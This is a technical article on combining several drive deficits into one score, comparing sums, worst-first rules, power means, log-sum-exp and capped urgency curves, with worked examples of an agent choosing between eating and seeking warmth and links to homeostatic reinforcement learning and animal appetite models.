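# Soft-minimum and power-mean aggregation of drive deficits

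## Drives, deficits and the ways to combine them

Soft-minimum and power-mean aggregation are two families of formulas for combining several unmet needs into one number. An agent that has to stay fed, warm and safe can use this number to compare its possible next actions, and the formula determines how much one severe shortfall weighs against several mild ones. The same formulas appear in models of animal feeding, robot control, poverty measurement and machine-learning training, often under different names.

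The vocabulary comes from the study of homeostasis, the process by which a body holds its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow bounds. A *drive* is a variable that the agent tries to keep at a target, the target is its *setpoint*, and the *deficit* is how far the drive falls short of it: zero is ideal and larger is worse. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each such variable. They measure one overall distance from that point to the setpoint, and they define reward as a fall in the distance. (They reserve the word "drive" for the distance itself.)

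Some authors measure fulfilment instead of deficit. In *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) give each of a robot's objectives a *fulfilment* between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success). This carries the same information as a deficit, except that higher values are better. Using a common scale matters more than which of the two is measured. A formula can combine a deficit in degrees with one in grams only after someone has decided how many degrees are as bad as how many grams, and El Mabsout and colleagues warn that a poor choice of scale distorts the priorities from the start.

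Suppose that an agent's deficits in food, warmth and safety are 8, 4 and 2 on a common scale. An action that leads to (7, 4, 2) is plainly an improvement, since it reduces one deficit and leaves the others unchanged. An action that leads to (6, 6, 2) is better for food but worse for warmth, so the deficits alone don't determine whether the agent should take it. As El Mabsout and colleagues observe, several objectives give only a partial ordering of the options. An agent that must pick one action needs a complete ordering, which an *aggregation rule* provides by giving every list of deficits a single score.

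### The sum and the worst-first rule

The obvious rule is to add the deficits. If an agent's deficits for hunger, cold and danger are (8, 4, 2), the sum is 14. An action that changes them to (10, 1, 1) lowers the sum to 12 and so counts as progress, even though it worsens hunger, which was already the largest deficit. The sum gives every unit of deficit the same weight, whichever drive it belongs to and however large that drive's deficit already is, so modest gains in other drives can offset a large loss in one. This is fine if every unit does the same harm, but most bodily needs become fatal when neglected enough.

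The opposite policy is to judge a state only by its largest deficit. This *worst-first rule* gets the last example right, because 10 is worse than 8. But it also ranks (7.9, 7.9, 7.9) ahead of (8, 0, 0), so an agent would let two fully met needs rise to deficits of 7.9 to reduce the largest by 0.1. It also gives (8, 4, 2), (8, 0, 0) and (8, 8, 8) the same score. If hunger is the largest deficit and is stuck at 8, improving warmth or safety doesn't change the score, so the agent may fixate on a need it cannot meet.

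Welfare economics has the same two extremes, with people in place of drives. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, reports the standard complaints that summing gives no incentive to share burdens more evenly and that considering only the worst-off ignores everyone else.

The worst-first rule has a further drawback for systems that learn by gradient, which adjust each input in whichever direction improves the score. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026) examines hard maxima and minima in a different setting, logical formulas that a neural network has to satisfy. There, a single item gets all of the learning signal and every other item gets exactly zero, whereas a smooth rule spreads the signal across the items.

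### The power mean

The power mean raises each deficit to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

Mₚ = ((d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks actions exactly as the sum does. As p grows, the largest deficit makes up a growing share of the total inside the root, and in the limit of infinite p only the largest counts. For any list of unequal deficits, the value increases with p. For (8, 4, 2) it is 4.67 at p = 1, 5.29 at p = 2, 6.18 at p = 4 and 6.98 at p = 8, and it approaches 8 as p grows further.

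The power mean approaches its limit, the largest deficit, slowly as p increases. Once that deficit dominates, the mean is roughly the deficit times n^(−1/p), because the sum is divided by n inside the root. With three drives, p has to reach about 109 before the mean is within one per cent of the largest deficit, 8. Leaving out the division removes this factor and doesn't change any ranking, as long as the number of drives stays the same.

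*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) uses a set of axioms to justify power means with p of at least 1. The axioms require, among other things, that the score rise with each entry, that it have the same units as the entries, and that an entry that is the same in two options not affect how they rank. Power means are the only functions that satisfy all of these. A further axiom, that evening out a harm without changing its average must never worsen the score, restricts p to 1 and above. At p = ½, which violates this axiom, (14, 0, 0) scores 1.56 and (8, 4, 2) scores 4.33, so an agent minimizing the score would prefer to concentrate the same total deficit in one drive.

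### Log-sum-exp

Log-sum-exp starts from the largest deficit and adds something for the rest. With a positive parameter T, the *temperature*, the formula is

LSE = T · ln(exp(d₁/T) + exp(d₂/T) + … + exp(dₙ/T))

For (8, 4, 2) it comes to 8.02 at temperature 1 and 8.34 at temperature 2. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the bound that makes it useful as a stand-in for the maximum:

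largest deficit ≤ LSE ≤ largest deficit + T · ln n

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) proves both bounds in one line. The sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so taking logarithms and multiplying by the temperature T gives the lower and upper bounds. As T falls to zero, the gap between the bounds closes and the rule becomes worst-first.

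The score reaches the upper end of the range when all the deficits are equal. More generally, the excess grows with the number of drives that tie for worst. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) treats this as a nuisance because, in planning paths for machines under logical constraints, the excess can make a violated constraint appear satisfied. For an agent with needs, it looks more like a merit, since two desperate needs are surely worse than one. At temperature 1, the list (8, 8, 2) scores 8.69, while (8, 4, 2) scores 8.02.

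As the temperature rises, T · ln n grows without limit. It is the same for every option, so it does not affect their ranking. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) in effect subtract it and call the result *mellowmax*. They show that mellowmax falls from the largest entry at zero temperature to the plain average at infinite temperature. For (8, 4, 2), it is 6.92 at temperature 1 and 6.14 at temperature 2, close to the power means at p = 8 and p = 4.

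Other equally smooth functions can approximate the maximum more closely than log-sum-exp, but not by much. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) compares log-sum-exp, at temperature 1, with every convex function that never drops below the maximum and whose slopes change no more abruptly. Log-sum-exp of n entries overshoots the maximum by at most ln n, while for large n any such function must overshoot somewhere by at least about 0.81 · ln n. For every n, some function has a smaller worst-case overshoot than log-sum-exp. With three entries, the smallest possible is 0.89, compared with 1.10 for log-sum-exp.

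The table applies the rules to (8, 4, 2) and to the three lists on which the sum and the worst-first rule went wrong.

| Rule | (8, 4, 2) | (10, 1, 1) | (8, 0, 0) | (7.9, 7.9, 7.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 4.67 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 7.90 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 5.29 | 5.83 | 4.62 | 7.90 |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 6.18 | 7.60 | 6.08 | 7.90 |
| Power mean, p = 8 | 6.98 | 8.72 | 6.97 | 7.90 |
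| Largest deficit | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 7.90 |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 1 | 8.02 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 2 | 8.34 | 10.04 | 8.07 | 10.10 |

Squaring the deficits is enough to reverse the sum's mistake, since (10, 1, 1) scores worse than (8, 4, 2) from p = 2 on. The worst-first mistake, in which (7.9, 7.9, 7.9) scores better than (8, 0, 0), appears only at extreme settings, with p above about 87 or a temperature below about 0.09.

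A power mean sets priorities by the ratios between deficits, while log-sum-exp at a fixed temperature uses their differences. Doubling every deficit doubles the power mean and leaves its priorities unchanged, but it moves log-sum-exp closer to worst-first. Adding the same amount to every deficit raises log-sum-exp by that amount and leaves its priorities unchanged. Cousins shows that every power mean with finite p approaches the plain average as the added amount grows. For (108, 104, 102), the power mean at p = 4 is 104.76 and the average is 104.67. Because the temperature has the same units as the deficits, a designer who switches from grams to kilograms has to change it too, but can keep the same p.

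### Counting up or counting down

A *soft-minimum* of fulfilments is a soft-maximum of deficits. The log-sum-exp soft-minimum is minus the log-sum-exp of the negated fulfilments. If fulfilment equals a constant minus the deficit, this soft-minimum equals that constant minus the log-sum-exp of the deficits, and the two rank every pair of actions alike. Log-sum-exp is greater than the largest deficit, so the soft-minimum is less than the lowest fulfilment.

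Power means can rank the same states differently when applied to fulfilments instead of deficits. On fulfilments, the useful values of p run downwards from 1 (the average) through 0 (the geometric mean) and −1 (the harmonic mean) to minus infinity (the lowest fulfilment only). Economists more often quote Atkinson's inequality-aversion parameter, which is 1 minus p and comes from the study of incomes. A strongly negative p on fulfilments is equivalent to a large positive p on deficits at the far limits, but in between the two can produce opposite rankings. For example, suppose that drives run from 0 to 10, and that one state has total failure in one drive and perfection in two, with deficits (10, 0, 0), while another has near-failure in all three, with deficits (9, 9, 9). On deficits at p = 4 the scores are 7.60 and 9.00, so the single failure is the better state. The corresponding fulfilments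 are (0, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 1), with harmonic means of 0 and 1, so near-failure in all three is now the better state, because a single zero makes any power mean with p at or below 0 equal to zero.

Cousins proves that, except for the average and the worst-first rule, flipping, shifting or stretching the scale cannot turn a fair power mean of benefits into a fair power mean of harms. The choice between measuring benefits and measuring harms therefore matters for power means but is only a matter of taste for log-sum-exp.

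### An average that can move the wrong way

The *softmax-weighted average* is closely related to log-sum-exp and often confused with it, partly because both are called "softmax". It weights each deficit dᵢ in proportion to exp(dᵢ/T), so larger deficits count for more. Like log-sum-exp, it ranges from the plain average at high temperature T to the largest deficit at low temperature. Unlike log-sum-exp, it can increase when a drive's deficit shrinks.

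When the deficits are 8 for hunger, 4 for warmth and 2 for a third drive, the weights at temperature 2 are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the weighted average is 7.29. If the agent warms itself and halves its warmth deficit to 2, the score rises to 7.46, even though no deficit has grown. The score rises because warmth loses weight, and most of that weight moves to hunger, the largest deficit. An agent using this rule would therefore choose to stay cold. Log-sum-exp falls over the same change, from 8.34 to 8.19, as it should.

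The quotient rule shows when this happens, and *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) works through the terms. The slope of the score with respect to one deficit is that deficit's weight times (1 + (dᵢ − average)/T), which is negative when the deficit is more than T below the weighted average. In the example the threshold is 5.29, so improving either warmth or safety counts against the agent. The slope of log-sum-exp is the weight alone, which is never negative.

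Asadi and Littman found another problem with the weighted average. When they used it in a standard learning algorithm on a toy problem with two states and two actions, the estimated values never settled, because the averaging rule created two fixed points and the algorithm kept moving between them. Mellowmax has one fixed point on the same problem, and the estimates converged directly to it.

### Caps on single drives

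All of these rules take the deficits as given. A designer can also make the scale of a single drive nonlinear before combining it with the others, and there are two points at which to do this.

A *surplus cap* is a limit, often the setpoint, past which further fulfilment of a drive earns no more credit. Without the cap a deficit can go negative, and in a sum a large surplus of food can then offset being cold, so that (−6, 8, 2) adds up to only 4. Power means have a different problem with negative entries, since at p = 2 a surplus of 6 counts the same as a shortage of 6, although sometimes the designer wants this. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formulates homeostasis both ways. One version uses the distance from the setpoint, so credit falls again above it and overeating is a failure too. The other uses a weighted sum of shortfalls only, which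 is a surplus cap at the setpoint.

A *deficit cap* is a limit past which a worsening deficit adds no further urgency. It limits how far one hopeless need can dominate the rest, but it also means that relieving a deep deficit has no effect until the deficit falls below the cap. With a cap of 6, deficits of (8, 4, 2) become (6, 4, 2). Hunger can then rise from 8 to 12 or fall from 8 to 7 without changing the result, while reducing cold by a point still counts in full.

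Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simulated agents on a reward with both caps. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and along the way they had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew with time and stayed within limits of 0 (satisfied) and 1, and the intrinsic reward was the fall in the sum of the three squares. Squaring makes the urgency curve steepen all the way to the cap and then stop dead: going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, and further neglect adds nothing. (Because Metoyer caps the need itself and not just its score, relief from 1 counts at once.)

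At the fastest growth rate in the trials, a neglected need rose from its starting level to the cap of 1 in ten steps. Some agents at this rate repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, which relieved one need while the other two stayed at the cap. In a check after the experiments, agents stuck in this loop had an average discounted return of −0.936, while each of 200 layouts had a route to the goal worth at least 0.966. The loop was therefore worse than reaching the goal even with the caps, but the caps stopped its penalty from growing once the two neglected needs had reached 1.

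## A worked example: three needs, one of which can hardly be met

An agent has deficits of 8 for warmth, 4 for food and 2 for water, and it has time for one action. Eating cuts the food deficit to 2 and leaves the others unchanged, giving (8, 2, 2). Walking to a draughty shelter cuts the warmth deficit only to 7.9, and the effort raises the food and water deficits by 0.5 each, giving (7.9, 4.5, 2.5).

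Eating looks like the sensible choice, since the walk adds ten times as much deficit as it removes, but not every rule ranks it first. The table below shows the power means as plain sums of powers, which, as Cousins points out, rank the actions the same way. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Do nothing | Eat | Seek warmth | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 12 | 14.9 | Eat |
| Summed squares | 84 | 72 | 88.9 | Eat |
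| Summed 4th powers | 4,368 | 4,128 | 4,344 | Eat |
| Summed 5th powers | 33,824 | 32,832 | 32,714 | Seek warmth |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 2 | 8.340 | 8.190 | 8.346 | Eat |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 1 | 8.021 | 8.005 | 7.937 | Seek warmth |
| Largest deficit | 8 | 8 | 7.9 | Seek warmth |

With power means, the agent switches from eating to walking to the shelter at a p of about 4.92, and with log-sum-exp the switch comes at a temperature of about 1.37. At p = 4, reducing the warmth deficit from 8 to 7.9 lowers the score by 201 (8⁴ − 7.9⁴). The walk raises it by 154 for food and 23 for water, so the net reduction is 24, compared with 240 for eating. At p = 5, the added warmth lowers the score by 1,997 and the walk raises it by 887, so the net reduction is 1,110, compared with 992 for eating. If the shelter reduced the warmth deficit by 0.09 instead of 0.1, an agent at p = 5 would eat.

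### Exchange rates

The *exchange rate* between two drives is how much extra deficit in one the rule accepts for one unit less in the other. It comes from the slopes of the score. Raising a deficit dᵢ slightly raises the sum of p-th powers by p · dᵢ^(p−1) per unit. Dividing by n and taking the root multiplies every slope by the same factor, which drops out when one slope is divided by another. For a power mean, the exchange rate of drive i against drive j is therefore

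(dᵢ / dⱼ)^(p−1)

For log-sum-exp, the slope is exp(dᵢ/T) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The sum drops out in the same way, and the rate is

exp((dᵢ − dⱼ)/T)

| Rule | Warmth (8) against food (4) | Warmth (8) against water (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Power mean, p = 5 | 16 | 256 |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 2 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
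| Log-sum-exp, T = 1 | 54.6 | 403 |
| Largest deficit | unlimited | unlimited |

At p = 4, then, the agent would accept up to 8 more units of hunger to be one unit warmer. Walking to the shelter uses five units of food and five of water for each unit of warmth gained. At p = 4, losing those ten units is as bad as losing about 0.7 of a unit of warmth, so the walk is better than doing nothing. At p = 2, it is as bad as losing 3.75 units of warmth, so the walk is worse than doing nothing.

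These rates hold only for small changes. Eating moves food from 4 to 2, and the second unit lowers the score much less than the first. At p = 4, going from 4 to 3 lowers the score by 175, and going from 3 to 2 lowers it by 65.

The exchange rates also change as the agent acts. Suppose the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and each meal reduces the food deficit by two units. Under the worst-first rule, the agent walks to the shelter six times in a row and ends at (7.4, 7, 5). Its warmth deficit has fallen by 0.6, but its total deficit has risen from 14 to 19.4. With log-sum-exp at temperature 1, it walks twice and then eats. At p = 5, it walks once and then eats, because one walk lowers the exchange rate of warmth against food from 16 to 9.5. A finite exchange rate still allows futile walks, but fewer of them, because each walk makes the neglected needs weigh more.

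A designer who tried to get the same effect with a weighted sum would have to give warmth a fixed weight above 30 for the walk to beat the meal. That weight would still apply when warmth is at 1 and food is at 8, when it shouldn't. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) shows a second limitation of weighted sums. It compares rules on two criteria, each running from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). On one test curve, an even compromise left both criteria at 0.562, while either extreme left one at 0 and the other at 1. All 99 weightings of the sum that Frommann tried selected an extreme, but a rule based on the largest weighted deviation could reach the compromises in between.

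### When no action changes warmth

Now the shelter is gone, and the warmth deficit stays at 8 whatever the agent does. The agent can eat, which leaves deficits of (8, 2, 2), take a sip of water, which leaves (8, 4, 1), or wait, which leaves (8, 4, 2). Eating is the most useful of the three and waiting the least.

Every finite p of 1 or more gives that order. At p = 4 the scores are 4,128, 4,353 and 4,368. Each includes the same 4,096 from warmth, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so only food and water affect the comparison. The same holds for log-sum-exp at any temperature above zero, since exp(8/T) appears inside the logarithm for all three actions. The worst-first rule scores all three at 8, so the agent has no reason to do anything.

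Economists call this disregard for unchanged items *separability*, and it is one of the axioms from which Cousins derives power means. He also uses a classical theorem of Debreu and Gorman, which states that every rule satisfying the standard axioms is an increasing function of a sum with one term per item. A frozen drive therefore adds only a constant to that sum, however large.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) shows how the worst-first rule breaks separability with an example that uses people's utilities instead of drive deficits, so higher is better. The lists (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie because the worst-off person has 1 in both. If that person gets 10 more in both lists, the minimum becomes 7 in one and 3 in the other, so they no longer tie. Similarly, how cold the agent is can determine whether it sees any difference between eating and waiting, even though neither affects the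 cold.

One exception is a power mean of fulfilments with p at or below 0, where a drive stuck at zero brings the indifference back.

Breaking ties is enough to remove the indifference. The *leximin* rule compares the worst items first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on. It ranks (8, 2, 2) as better than (8, 4, 2), and the lecture notes list it among the separable rules. No formula can turn leximin into a single score, but a weighted sum of the sorted items comes close if the weights fall steeply enough. Another common fix is to add a small multiple of the sum to the largest deficit. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), which is about agents that learn with several objectives, does this because a pure minimum can't distinguish the outcome (1, 2) from (1, 1). Frommann uses a multiple of 0.001 for the same purpose.

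Neither repair stops the agent from walking to the shelter. Leximin still puts 7.9 ahead of 8 before it looks at anything else. With Frommann's multiple the walk scores 7.915 and the meal 8.012, and the multiple would have to exceed about 0.034 before the agent ate. So there are two faults here that need different cures. Pursuing a deficit that barely responds comes from too high an exchange rate, which can happen at p = 5 as well as under the worst-first rule. Indifference under a deficit that doesn't respond at all comes from ignoring every drive except the worst, and no smooth rule on deficits has it. (Trained agents can also stall for another reason, when every action makes some objective worse.)

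### Small differences, noisy choices

A correct ranking is all that a perfect optimizer needs. Real choosers make mistakes, and for them the size of the difference matters too.

At p = 4, with warmth fully met, eating lowers the power mean from 3.09 to 1.81, a gain of 1.28. With warmth at 8, the same meal lowers it from 6.18 to 6.09, a gain of 0.087. The meal reduces hunger equally in both cases, but the fourth root makes the score less sensitive to that reduction when the total inside the root is large. With log-sum-exp at temperature 1, the gain falls even more, from 1.38 to 0.016. Without the root, the meal lowers the sum of fourth powers by 240 in both cases.

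Even p = 2 has some of this effect. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) uses straight-line distance from the setpoints to measure overall need, and derives the general result that the reward for meeting one need shrinks as the deviation in another grows. With the numbers here, the reward for the meal falls from 1.64 to 0.68.

A standard model of a noisy chooser is the Boltzmann or softmax rule, under which the odds of one action over another are exp(difference in value / noise). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the rule from axioms, including that the odds between two actions shouldn't depend on which other actions are available. The noise parameter is separate from the temperature in log-sum-exp. With noise of 0.5 and power-mean scores at p = 4, an agent choosing between eating and waiting eats 93 per cent of the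 time when it is warm and 54 per cent of the time when it is cold.

Changing the units of the score doesn't resolve this. Multiplying every score by a factor has the same effect as dividing the noise by that factor, as *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes for the softmax that language models use to pick words. An agent that used summed fourth powers with noise of about 94 would eat 93 per cent of the time whether warm or cold. But its choices would be almost random for small needs, since reducing water from 2 to 1 is worth only 15, and almost fixed for large ones, since reducing warmth from 8 to 7 is worth 1,695.

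Errors in a learner's value estimates cause a similar problem. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference in value between the best and second-best actions the *action gap*. According to a bound in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), an estimation error can lead the agent to choose a worse action only where the gap is at most twice the error. If the estimates are off by up to 0.05, errors could change the decision to eat when the agent is cold (a gap of 0.087) but not when it is warm (1.28). *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) argues for learning methods that widen the gap.

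*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) clearly states the standard reply that a small gap makes a mistake more likely but also means the mistake loses little. This is true when the loss is measured by the agent's own score. It is true of the actual harm to the agent only if two units of hunger do less harm to a cold body than to a warm one. If they do the same harm to both, the power mean understates the loss by a factor of about 15, and the reply fails.

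It also isn't obvious that small gaps in themselves hurt a learner. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained agents on a chain of 50 states with a choice of left or right in each. Agents that discounted later rewards heavily and had to share estimates between neighbouring states failed to learn the task. Such failures were usually attributed to small gaps, but multiplying all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times as large, hardly changed performance. The researchers concluded that the problem was how much the gaps differed from state to state, and they got better results by having the agent learn logarithms of values, which made the gaps more even. The unevenness in their task came from discounting, not aggregation, so the result applies here only by analogy. But both versions of the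 p = 4 rule also produce uneven gaps. With the power mean, the value of a meal varies with how cold the agent is, while with summed powers, the value of reducing a deficit by one unit varies with how large that deficit already is.

In Metoyer's experiments, a standard learner missed the right action even though it scored best. He gave some simulated agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with that action learned to reach the goal, against 71 of 80 without it. Yet over a whole episode, agents could earn at most 0.75 by relieving the needs, which was the needs' starting score and less than they could earn by reaching the goal. On a smaller grid, where he could compute the best policy, that policy used the extra action once or twice, still reached the goal, and gained at most 0.048 from the action. A penalty of 0.1 per use was enough for agents to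 learn to reach the goal in every run.

### A cap on the deficit

A deficit cap removes the incentive to pursue warmth. With a cap of 6, the warmth term is the same for all three actions, so the walk to the shelter uses up food and water without any benefit to the score. At p = 4, the scores become 1,568 for doing nothing, 1,328 for eating and 1,745 for the walk, and the walk loses at every other finite p too. The cap helps less under the worst-first rule, where all three actions score 6 and the agent becomes indifferent between them instead of pursuing warmth.

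The cap causes a problem when the agent can get warm. Suppose the agent could build a fire that cuts the deficit from 8 to 6 with no side effects. Without the cap, this is worth 2,800 at p = 4, more than eleven times as much as the meal. With the cap, it is worth zero, less than a sip of water that takes thirst from 2 to 1.9. A larger fire that cuts the deficit to 5 earns credit only for the last unit, 671 instead of 3,471. An agent that looks only one action ahead and has to lower the deficit one unit at a time never starts.

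The cap also means that abandoning a need altogether can improve the score. Two deficits of 6 contribute 2,592 to the capped score at p = 4. If one rises to 12 and the other falls to 0, their contribution halves, even though the total deficit is unchanged and one of the deficits has doubled.

A soft cap reduces the slope past the threshold without bringing it to zero. One version keeps the fourth power up to 6 and then continues in a straight line at the slope reached there, 864 per unit. The walk's tenth of a unit of warmth is now worth 86 instead of 201. That is less than the 177 lost by taking the walk, so the agent eats. The fire that takes warmth from 8 to 6 is worth 1,728, so the agent builds it. With the same construction at other powers, the agent can still choose the walk over the meal, but the switch comes between p = 7 and p = 8 instead of between 4 and 5.

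Statisticians face nearly the same choice when they fit a line to data with wild outliers. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) contrasts two kinds of penalty. The Huber loss grows linearly for large errors, which limits the pull of any one data point. Tukey's biweight levels off, so a distant enough point has no pull. Penalties that level off are never convex, which makes the best fit harder to compute and is also why the capped agent gains by letting one need go. Another reason to favour the soft cap is that a distant data point may well be a recording error that should be ignored, whereas a deficit of 8 is usually a real need.

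S-shaped urgency curves, which *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) offers as an example for a conversational agent's needs, lie between the two. Their slope gets very small but never reaches zero. The paper's argument for a nonlinear curve is that small deficits should press weakly and large ones sharply. An S-curve has that property only up to its midpoint, so the position of the midpoint matters at least as much as the choice of a nonlinear curve. If the midpoint is 5 and the width parameter is 1, reducing the warmth deficit from 8 to 6 lowers urgency by 0.22, the same as reducing the food deficit from 4 to 2.

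### When the agent doesn't know whether warmth is attainable

So far the agent has known what each action would do, but more often it has to guess. Suppose an attempt at a fire raises the food and water deficits by 0.5 each whether or not it works. Success cuts the warmth deficit to 2, and failure leaves it at 8. The table gives the chance of success above which the attempt has a better expected score than the alternative, which is still the meal.

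| Rule | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| Sum | 50% |
| Summed squares | 31% |
| Summed 4th powers | 10% |
| Summed 4th powers, soft cap from 6 | 14% |
| Summed 4th powers, hard cap at 6 | 33% |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 5.5% |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 1 | 0.9% |
| Largest deficit | anything above 0 |

Summed fourth powers and the power mean at p = 4 rank all certain outcomes alike, but they can rank uncertain ones differently, as they do here. The power mean's fourth root compresses high scores more than low ones, so a failed attempt adds relatively little to the expected score and the agent will accept a lower chance of success.

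An agent can also represent the chance of success separately from the urgency of the need. In the design described by *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), each agent rates a plan by the strength of the need and the relief it expects, then accounts for the plan's probability of success. If the probability multiplies the rest, an urgent need with no workable plan gets no effort, and no cap is needed. People seem to do something similar. According to motivational intensity theory, which *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* reviews, effort rises with the difficulty of a task, then drops sharply once success looks impossible or not worth the trouble. The importance of the goal normally sets only the upper limit on effort. When people can't tell how hard the task is, importance can determine effort directly. A large deficit could also be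 most misleading in that situation.

Often the agent can learn the probability of success only by trying. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a fire is possible at all, and that a possible fire catches on half of the attempts. The first attempt then has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 17 per cent, and after two it falls to 10 per cent. Meanwhile hunger and thirst grow, so the agent should require a higher chance of success before it tries again. If it compares only the next outcomes, using summed fourth powers, it tries twice and then eats. Under the worst-first rule it tries seven times, until the food deficit reaches 7.5 and a success would no longer reduce the largest deficit.

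Looking only at the next outcome undervalues an attempt if a success would show that the method works and can be used again. In the textbook version of this problem, an agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is either good or bad. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) describes the best policy, which is to keep taking the risky option while the belief that it is good stays above a cut-off, then switch permanently to the safe one. Persistence at a need that may be unattainable is therefore fixation only when the failures stop affecting the decision, as they do under the worst-first rule.

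The opposite error is to give up without having tried. Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, had 279 people choose repeatedly between a certain loss and a costly attempt to avoid it. In one task they could fight a robber for their tips, and in the other they could repair a failing factory machine. The success rates ran from about 8 to 92 per cent, and participants could learn them only from their own attempts. In the best-fitting model, each person had a single starting belief about whether acting would work, shared by both tasks. Someone whose starting belief is too low never acts, and so never sees the results that would correct it.

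This is how Bayesian theories explain learned helplessness, in which an animal that has met unavoidable harm in one place fails to escape avoidable harm in another. As *Internality and the internalisation of failure* summarizes the theory, an environment that the animal can't control isn't worth exploring. The animal is right to apply this to the first place, but wrong to carry the belief over to a place where escape is possible. For the agent in the cold, the aggregation rule determines how pessimistic it can be and still make a first attempt. At a 20 per cent chance of success, an agent using summed fourth powers tries to light the fire. An agent with a hard cap at 6 eats instead, so it doesn't find out whether the fire would have caught.

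## How animals combine needs: the homeostatic drive function and unbalanced diets

Power means also appear in a theory of how animals decide what to eat and drink. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), proposed a formula for an animal's overall need, and several later models of appetite reuse it:

D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each d is a deficit, and a surplus past the setpoint also counts as a deficit. Here n is a power (no longer the number of drives) and m is a root. Reward is again the fall in overall need, so an animal that drinks past its setpoint is punished.

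If m equals n, D is the power mean without the division by the number of drives. If they differ, D is that quantity raised to the power n/m, which doesn't change the order of any two states. So n alone determines which bodily state is better and sets the exchange rate between hunger and thirst, as p did in the worked example. The root m determines how large the differences in D between states are. Their size matters when an animal weighs a meal against the effort of getting it, takes a gamble, or trades need now against need later.

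### Reward as a fall in need

Even if a fall in need is rewarding, an animal that discounts the future doesn't benefit from making itself hungry and then eating, as Keramati and Gutkin showed in their 2014 paper. Discounting means multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an animal with an overall need of 8 can reach its setpoint in two steps. If its need falls to 4 and then to 0, it earns 4 plus 0.9 × 4, or 7.6. If its need first rises to 10 and then falls to 0, it earns −2 plus 0.9 × 10, or 7. Without discounting both routes earn 8, because the animal gets back in full whatever it loses on the way. For any route that ends at the setpoint,

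discounted reward = starting need − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of the needs that follow

The animal can't change its starting need, so the route with the most reward is the one with the least accumulated need.

This proof requires the animal to reach its setpoint, which it can't do if one need can't be met. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, proved the same equivalence for an agent that keeps acting indefinitely. Their proof assumes only that the bodily variables stay within bounds, so it covers an agent that never gets warm.

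Neither proof depends on how the agent combines its needs. An agent that used the worst-first rule, which defines need as the largest deficit, would also maximize its reward by minimizing its need. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to choose one exponent over another.

The exponents do affect which route has the least accumulated need. In an example from the 2011 paper, an animal learns from a cue that cold will lower its temperature, and it can shiver in advance. Keramati and Gutkin found that it should warm itself by about half the coming drop, so that it is slightly too hot before the cold and slightly too cold after. With only one variable, overall need is the deviation raised to the power n/m. If n/m is 2 and the drop is 4 degrees, two deviations of 2 degrees add up to a need of 8, while a single deviation of 4 degrees gives 16. If m equals n, both totals are 4, and even slight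 discounting favours waiting for the cold. Shivering in advance is therefore worthwhile only if n is larger than m.

Rats do prepare in this way. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

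### How one need weakens the reward for another

The 2014 paper requires n > m > 1 and lists four properties that follow for an animal below its setpoints. All four come from the slope of D. If S is the sum of the n-th powers, a small reduction in deficit dⱼ earns, per unit,

(n/m) · dⱼⁿ⁻¹ · S^(1/m − 1)

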